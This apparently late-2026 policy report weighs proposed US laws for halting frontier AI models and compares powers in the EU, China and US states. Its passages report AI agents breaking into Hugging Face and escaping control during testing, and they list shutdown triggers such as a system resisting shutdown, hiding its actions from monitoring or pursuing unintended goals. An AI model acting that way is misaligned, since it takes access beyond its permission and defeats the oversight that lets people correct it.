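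Government purchasing could favour incumbents too. OpenAI's blueprint would stop federal agencies from using frontier systems that lack a recognised safety evaluation. If CAISI had a backlog and tested the largest developers first, a smaller company with a frontier model could lose government customers while it waited. Large companies can also send engineers to Washington to explain their models and comment on draft tests, as OpenAI did during the GPT-5.6 review, while a small company may have nobody to spare.

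Developers who publish their models' parameters also worry about binding review because they cannot recall copies or monitor how people use them. A rule that assumed every developer could do both would favour companies that keep their models on their own servers. Lehane wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", whereas Hassabis would apply his tests to open and closed models alike.

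OpenAI's broader reply is that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because frontier laboratories now largely write their own rules. This is true of the laboratories' power over the public, but a law that made existing companies more accountable could also make it harder for new ones to compete with them.

OpenAI's lobbying record doesn't fit well with a long-standing plan to burden its rivals with expensive rules. The company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and lobbied against the less strict SB 53 in 2025. Lehane attributes its later changes of mind on state bills to the recent jump in capabilities, though its July break-in at Hugging Face also gave it a reason to look more cautious.

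### The commercial case for written rules

Predictability is the best-documented commercial motive. In July, after weeks of improvised reviews, Lehane wrote that companies needed "a consistent and repeatable approach" from government. Hassabis, whose company was discussing its newest models with officials, said that doing this "in an ad hoc fashion isn't very sustainable". A company that knows the tests and the deadline can plan a launch and promise customers a date. It can also cite them if officials treat a rival more leniently.

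This argument came before the Fable 5 suspension, which strengthened it. OpenAI published its blueprint ten days before the order, Amodei's essay also appeared before it, and Hassabis had been preparing his plan for months.

A binding rule can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei said Anthropic's six-week training delay was "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in six weeks. Altman and Brockman likewise argued that shared standards would keep more careful companies from falling behind, and said OpenAI's September pause in training had seriously hurt its competitive position.

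According to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman*, Altman had said in September that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. The two positions are compatible because one company can stop for a few weeks on its own, but it will find a longer delay hard to justify to staff and investors while competitors carry on. If the danger is real, a common limit would serve the public as well as the companies, although an American law would not by itself slow developers abroad.

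Companies also need the public to trust their products. Lehane wrote that technical leadership would matter little if people and governments did not trust AI enough to adopt it. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. An independent test may reassure a hospital or bank more than a developer's own claims, but only if the tester can publish bad results.

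The documents offer less support for the idea that developers want regulation as protection from lawsuits. OpenAI's blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors", meaning general immunity for companies that comply, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has taken a similar position. Even without immunity, a developer could argue in court that passing the government's tests showed it had taken reasonable care. That would benefit developers, but neither company gives it as a reason for regulation.

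Amodei published his November principles about two weeks after Anthropic went public in the largest initial offering in history, so by then the company had public shareholders to consider. They might welcome rules that make another sudden shutdown less likely, but they might also dislike a law that lets officials halt training or delay the company's best product. The shares rose more than 10% on the day of the essay, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of it. Anthropic had already asked in June, well before the listing, for a power to block releases. The timing doesn't establish whether shareholders influenced the proposal.

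### One national rulebook without a licence

Free-market critics often share the companies' wish for a single federal standard. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned at an event in May that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation, Broadband Breakfast reports in *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Andy Jung of TechFreedom, another free-market group, said at the same event that preempting state laws becomes harder the longer Congress waits. Large technology companies were increasingly lobbying for preemption.

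Some of these critics also welcome testing, as long as developers do not need the government's permission to release a model. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, supported CAISI's voluntary agreements because companies may lack the government's information about foreign adversaries, according to a press extract published by Encode, an AI policy group. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, called OpenAI's blueprint reasonable. He thought a civilian agency testing mostly in the open was less likely to gradually become a licensing system than the classified process in Trump's June order.

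These views are close to OpenAI's June position and far from Hassabis's compulsory pass. They also depend on a competent tester. In *What Should Be Done*, a post in his newsletter, Ball doubted that the administration could produce a good safety standard soon, because so few of its people had frontier AI experience, but he accepted that the dangers were serious. Amodei's demand for stronger powers met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review.

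### The charge that companies want weak rules

Other critics fear that the companies will get a law that is too weak. Mowshowitz liked much of OpenAI's blueprint but argued that million-dollar fines would not deter companies of this size, and that even billion-dollar fines might not be enough without a way to force compliance. He also worried that Congress would preempt the state laws with a weaker federal one and then fail to enforce it, which would leave the public with less protection than before.

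Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think even a power to block would fail if officials used it case by case, because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers. Common Dreams quotes their warning that Amodei's plan could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". That would also be regulatory capture, but through lenient rules rather than the expensive ones a moat requires. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that the proposed 60- to 90-day wait would not stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

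Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, questioned OpenAI's support for stronger standards because the company had earlier opposed regulation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI made a similar complaint about Anthropic. He had been fairly kind to its October draft bill, but at the end of November he pointed out that the bill was the only federal one the company had used its influence to support, and that it did not attempt what Amodei's essay recommended. He concluded that Anthropic wanted to automate AI development with as little democratic oversight as possible.

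The draft and the essay do differ, but Bullock's conclusion about motive goes further than the evidence. Anthropic also supported transparency laws in three states, and a company can change its mind in six weeks. Bullock proposed a fair test, in which someone writes the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports the bill.

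## What would the bills in Congress let officials do?

Two bills in Congress set out detailed powers to stop a frontier model, and neither had become law by 4 December 2026. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that threatens a catastrophe. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security shut down a system after it has caused serious harm or escaped control. Three senators also negotiated their own version but published no text. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any that do not pass by 3 January 2027.

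| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | The federal government; exact powers unsettled |
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | An incident that has already happened outside testing | A model that the government considers unsafe |
| Before release | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |
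| Internal use | Yes | Unclear | Unsettled |
| Time limits | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | None on the order | Unsettled |
| Court review | After a final order | Available at once | A company could challenge a block |
| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and possibly prison | Up to $20 million a day | Unsettled |
| State law | Overrides it on three subjects | No clause | Overrides it on certain risks |
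| Status | In House committee | Introduced in July | Stalled in September |

### Commerce orders under the FRONTIER Act

The longest bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's June framework. Developers would have to publish a report on each such model by the day of its release. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

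The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and could also do so without a referral. An order could apply to part of the model's use, for example by barring certain customers or allowing the model to run only with specified safeguards.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the same scale as in Anthropic's October draft. The model would have to cause the harm by helping someone make or use a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

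The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now or soon, but the deaths could come later. A court might read "imminent" more strictly. Even so, this condition looks much easier to meet than the one in Anthropic's October draft, and the secretary would not need a judge's permission before acting.

The secretary would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this if the danger left no time. If the order arrived on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. The order would expire by 15 April unless the secretary replaced it with a final order, which would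 require a written finding with facts and reasons. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding.

Courts could not review a provisional order, except on certain constitutional claims, until the secretary issued a final one. If the secretary withdrew the provisional order or let it lapse, the developer might never get a court ruling on whether the evidence justified it. The Fable 5 suspension lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have begun and ended before any ordinary court review. Anthropic would at least have received the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

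The bill also sets weak requirements for technical evidence. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a final order only if the department has published methods for judging the risk, so a secretary could avoid the duty by never publishing any. A new under secretary for AI security would give advice, but the secretary could overrule it.

If the FRONTIER Act passed, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by using the act's powers. This limit addresses one complaint about the Commerce Department's action in June, which relied on a power Congress had designed for exports. Officials could still use export law for another reason, such as keeping a model away from a foreign government, but a developer that doubted the stated reason could sue.

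The bill does not require government testing or a waiting period before release, so the secretary could block a model but would not be guaranteed time to examine it first. Because a developer could publish its report on launch day, Commerce would depend on evaluators and on developers' own risk and incident reports for earlier warning.

### Shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill written by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems and cut off users in an emergency. It would cover companies earning at least $500 million a year from systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop.

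The secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of CISA, could order a company to use those means after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds require no casualties, such as a system interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

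*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, since the power would apply only after an incident has happened. An alarming test result would not be enough, so the bill would do little to stop a dangerous model from reaching its first customers.

Rep. Ted Lieu cited OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face when he announced the bill, according to his office's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. The bill may not have covered that break-in, because it excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its agents when they escaped. Officials could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment.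 The published text is dated 13 July, before OpenAI's role became public, so the sponsors may not have considered this problem when drafting it.

The bill applies only to companies that offer a covered system to outsiders, so it would not affect a developer that had released nothing. It is less clear whether officials could act if a company sold one model and lost control of another that it had kept in-house.

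A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the secretary would have five days to answer. If no answer came, the request would fail. The company would have to obey in the meantime, but it could challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. It would not have to wait for a second, final order, so it could reach a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. A shutdown order would have no expiry date, so a company that lost in court would depend on officials to lift it.

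A company that ignored a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, Roll Call reported. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, or about $137 million a day, the maximum fine would be about 15% of daily revenue. The FRONTIER Act's $10 million fine for a single violation would be about 7% of one day's revenue. A company determined to keep its best model running might pay either fine. Executives would probably be deterred more by the FRONTIER Act's criminal penalty of up to 10 years in prison for deliberately violating an order.

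### The Senate talks and Warner's bill

The Senate negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. They already had a bill in July, when Anthropic objected to it. Their discussions gained urgency after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that the resignation was the bill's main motivation, but since the bill came first, the resignation can only have revived the effort.

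The senators' plan was based on a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was meeting this duty and send government auditors to test the company's products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The senators also discussed letting the government block the release of models it considered unsafe and letting companies challenge a block in federal court.

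A duty of care would let officials question how carefully a company works as well as how dangerous its model is. Its effect would depend on what counts as "reasonable", and Reuters could not find out what the senators meant by the word. The definition matters in cases like Fable 5, where Anthropic had tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours, which sounds reasonable, yet officials thought one bypass was enough to withdraw the model.

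*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the parties lacked an agreement and that the committee could not take up the bill until the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He said he was frustrated by that.

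At least three questions remained open in September: who would run the tests, how much power officials would have, and which state laws the bill would override. Stan said the main fight was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The senators have not said which disagreement ended the talks. The president had also suggested that he would not sign a bill with new AI rules, which gave both parties less reason to compromise.

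In July, Senator Mark Warner proposed the Secure AI Development Act, which would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment but leave incident reporting voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). On 29 September, he asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. This bill would create an AI Safety Board and provide for 45 days' access to a model before release, compared with up to 30 days in the June executive order.

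Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if one senator objects, and Cruz objected. The attempt revealed little about the bill's support, since it would have failed even if the other 99 senators had favoured the bill. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner promised to keep pushing it.

### Federal floor or federal ceiling?

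The longest-running dispute is over what a federal law would do to state laws. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling bars them from requiring more. If Congress required one safety audit a year and California required two, a developer in California would need two under a floor but only one under a ceiling.

Supporters of a ceiling want a single set of rules, which a floor would not provide because it would add federal duties without removing state ones. Opponents fear that Congress would replace working state laws with weaker or unenforced federal rules. Either side may therefore prefer no federal law to a compromise, since without a federal law states keep their powers and companies avoid a federal power to block their models.

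Obernolte and Trahan faced this dispute in June, when they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft was nearly 300 pages long, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, and covered subjects from workforce training to international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Most of the criticism concerned its three-year override of state AI laws.

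Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophe and loss of control. But he argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Other opponents called the draft "a giveaway to the AI industry".

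The draft gave state attorneys general a role in penalising companies, but the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. States would have had to rely on federal officials to finish those cases.

The FRONTIER Act would override state law more narrowly. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the change from a blanket override to one covering three functions: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, enforce general consumer and civil rights law, and set rules for their own use of AI. The sponsors want to displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to their summary.

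Those are the main state laws on frontier safety, so although the override covers few subjects, it would remove most of what states have done on this one. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their first federal safety framework, but the FRONTIER Act does not delay the override until then. California could therefore lose its disclosure rules months before the federal replacement took effect. Congress could avoid this gap by making both take effect on the same day.

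The bill's wording could also lead to lawsuits. The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. California could argue that a law it passed in 2025 imposes nothing new, although the sponsors plainly intend to override that law.

Since the election, the two main House efforts have moved towards setting a federal minimum that states could exceed. Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Companies would lose most of the benefit of a federal override, because the stricter state laws are the ones they worry about. Her revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report summarised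 in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give officials emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

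Maloy emphasised that Utah, her state, could set its own safeguards. Her support shows that a Republican can favour a floor for a traditional conservative reason, the independence of the states. The sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text. Until they publish it, outsiders can't judge how much evidence officials would need or how quickly a developer could challenge an order.

### The objections of Trump and Cruz

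Trump objects to new regulation in general. In a post on 14 September, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he also called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". On the same day, he said that existing law already gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies.

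The argument about existing powers is the strongest of these, since the administration used export law to stop Fable 5 without waiting for Congress. But that use of the law is limited and its legality is untested, so a similar order could fail when officials need it.

Trump also argued that regulation could ruin the industry, but that depends on the kind of regulation. The FRONTIER Act would leave most releases alone unless the secretary found a catastrophic risk. A ban on advanced development would come much closer to ruining the industry.

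Cruz wrote on X that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, so he accepts that Congress should deal with some dangers. But he cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, and in September he gave another reason for delay, saying the bill still lacked bipartisan support. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, also warned against rushing AI legislation. Thune was more optimistic and thought Congress could set guardrails against the most serious threats without harming America's position in the AI race.

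In an August letter to the administration, five Democratic senators argued that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models, because a business can't rely on an American product that officials might withdraw without warning. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes their conclusion that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework". This is a good answer to the claim that any law would help China, but it doesn't show that a particular bill would be predictable. A secretary acting under the FRONTIER Act could still surprise a company with a provisional order.

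### Stricter designs

Other proposals would forbid some models altogether or make release depend on a review. Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act would do the latter until its deadline passes.

A 2025 U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in an Energy Department evaluation programme. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would test for loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would use the results to recommend permanent rules, possibly including licences.

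An advantage of that order is that officials would gain experience of testing before Congress decided which results should keep a model off the market. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation in September 2026.

Pramila Jayapal, a House Democrat, has proposed a framework based on charters. In banking, a charter is a company's permission to operate, so it gives officials control over the whole business as well as its individual products.

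The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Bernie Sanders in the Senate and Greg Casar in the House, would bar the release of superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

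Some of those criteria describe what AI systems can already do. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission in July, and developers use models to speed up their own research. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban could cover current models. If a system had to meet them all, officials would need to test for each one, including resistance to being shut down, before applying the ban. Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, plans a separate bill against models capable of recursive self-improvement, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards.

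The newest proposal is the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill written for legislators to adopt. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published it on 4 December. The bill would ban the most dangerous systems and require independent safety testing before a system is used or deployed. Because testing would be required before use, the rule would also cover models used only in-house.

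### What divided government makes possible

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. From January they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, while Trump remains president. An exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. That figure combines two issues, so it may include people who worry about electricity bills but have no opinion on whether Commerce should be able to suspend a model.

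The new Democratic majority could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans, assuming every member voted and every Democrat was in favour. Only a few House Republicans have led the bills described here.

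A law that lets officials block a model's release therefore probably needs Trump's consent. The June order and his agreement with the companies show that he will accept some oversight if it is voluntary. To get him to sign a binding law, Democrats might have to offer a limit on how strict state laws can be, just as Trahan and Jacobs are moving away from that idea. States with new Democratic governments may also pass stricter laws. Companies would then want a single standard more, but Democrats would have more to lose by agreeing to one.

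Democrats will gain control of committee agendas, though not a veto-proof majority. Cruz will no longer decide whether the Senate Commerce Committee takes up an AI bill. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, has published a framework that would require developers to report loss of control, dangerous cyber capabilities and unsafe recursive self-improvement. Warner may become chairman of the Intelligence Committee. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, will join the House. He wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for violations.

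These members may also compete with one another. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against creating one to protect their own authority. A bill on model safety could involve the committees for commerce, science, homeland security and intelligence, each with a different idea of which agency should be in charge. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, might help the committees agree on a text, but it cannot send a bill to a vote.

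Congressional committees can conduct oversight without the president's signature. They can call officials and company executives to testify, and they can subpoena documents. They could seek the secret August testing framework and the evidence behind the order against Fable 5, both of which the administration has withheld. What they learn could help Congress write better rules, but the administration may resist, and a long fight over documents could take up much of the session.

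Congress could also add smaller measures to bills that Trump wants to sign. In November, members of both parties tried to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. In 2027, Congress could use the same approach to increase the budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre or to create a legal duty to report incidents. Either measure would probably be easier to pass than a stop order, because a president who opposes new restrictions on AI companies would have less to object to.

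## Where can governments already block a model?

The European Union and China both have laws written for AI that let officials keep a model off their markets. The EU lets developers release first and gives officials the power to intervene, while China makes most public chatbots register before launch. The American states with frontier AI laws rely on disclosure, and the United Kingdom has a well-funded testing institute with no legal power over developers.

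### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm. The risks include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as in the American proposals, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office of the Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties.

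The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in Anthropic's June framework. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. If a developer knows on 1 March that a planned training run will cross it, the notice is due by 15 March, perhaps months before release. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate models on its own initiative, and it must publish a list of the models covered. The June executive order, by contrast, uses a classified threshold for coverage.

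A developer that has notified the Commission does not have to wait for permission to release its model. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. Georgetown's CSET notes that they must also go through the code's risk-management process before release. Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta did not, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the release goes ahead if the office does nothing.

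*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts for this. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, issued in July 2026, they may receive source code, trained parameters and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the experts do. American testers get this kind of access only when a developer agrees.

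Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a developer reduce a risk only after its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate", but a court would probably expect strong evidence because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The Commission can also accept a developer's promises and make them binding. That would have suited the Fable 5 case, in which Anthropic offered a new classifier and closer cooperation.

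A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine under *Article 101* of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

The July regulation also lets the Commission act faster. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This power is the closest equivalent in EU law to the stop orders proposed in Congress. The regulation sets no expiry date for these orders.

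The Commission would first have to find, at least on the face of the evidence, that the developer had broken the act, not just that the model was dangerous. This may make little difference in practice, because the act obliges developers to reduce systemic risks, and officials could treat a poorly controlled danger as a breach. A developer might also argue that the Commission exceeded its authority. The AI Act required the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and fines, and Article 93 provides for requests, not emergency orders. No court will have to settle this until the Commission issues such an order.

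Before the Commission fines a developer, it must share its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. It can also review all the Commission's other decisions under the act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a decision, so a developer that wanted to keep selling would have to ask the court to suspend it temporarily.

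### Four months of enforcement

The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent formal questions to developers, but it had not announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine under them.

The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

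The Commission took a harder tone in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A spokesman said that providers should "get their house in order" and that officials could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their incidents, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

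On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but her officials still lacked an overall picture. The officials had learned of some cases from the press, and Virkkunen said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Most of the American bills also depend on incident reports, so their sponsors should expect the same difficulty.

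The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent questions and was assessing the replies.

Any case will have to deal with the act's exemption for research. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption covers testing, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU can require companies to report a model while it is still in training but can do little about an accident at that stage.

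Staffing also limits the EU AI Office. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) described the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and cited a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that campaigners and researchers wrote to EU leaders in November. They said the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those claims.

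Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. This gives the Commission a political reason to reserve a recall for a very clear case. Bertuzzi expects that, even without a recall, some advanced models might launch a few weeks late in the EU while companies finish their compliance work.

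### China's registration system

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, come much closer to an approval regime. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to that public. If a covered service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials call this a filing, not a licence, but in practice a company needs the registration before it can launch.

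A technical standard published in 2024 sets numerical pass marks for the test. The company assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The second limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything. Regulators also try out the service themselves.

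These tests mostly concern what a chatbot tells its users. The standard lists five groups of risks. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system or split the country. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A model that is very good at hacking could still pass, because nobody has to measure how much it would help an attacker. Chinese officials have discussed weapons and loss of control in a separate governance framework since 2024, but it is non-binding guidance.

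Registration commonly takes several months, and the measures set no deadline after which a company may launch without it. The regulator had listed 302 registered services by the end of 2024. It publishes the names of the services and their providers, but not test results or its reasons for rejecting a service. Officials can also order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service, and the measures create no special appeal process.

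### New York, California and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through certain weapons or through model behavior that involved little human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the state attorney general could have sued if the developer judged badly.

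Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The final version dropped a ban on releasing dangerous models. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it sets up a state office to oversee them. When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the state will be able to fine developers that break these rules but not block a release because the model is dangerous.

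In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting.

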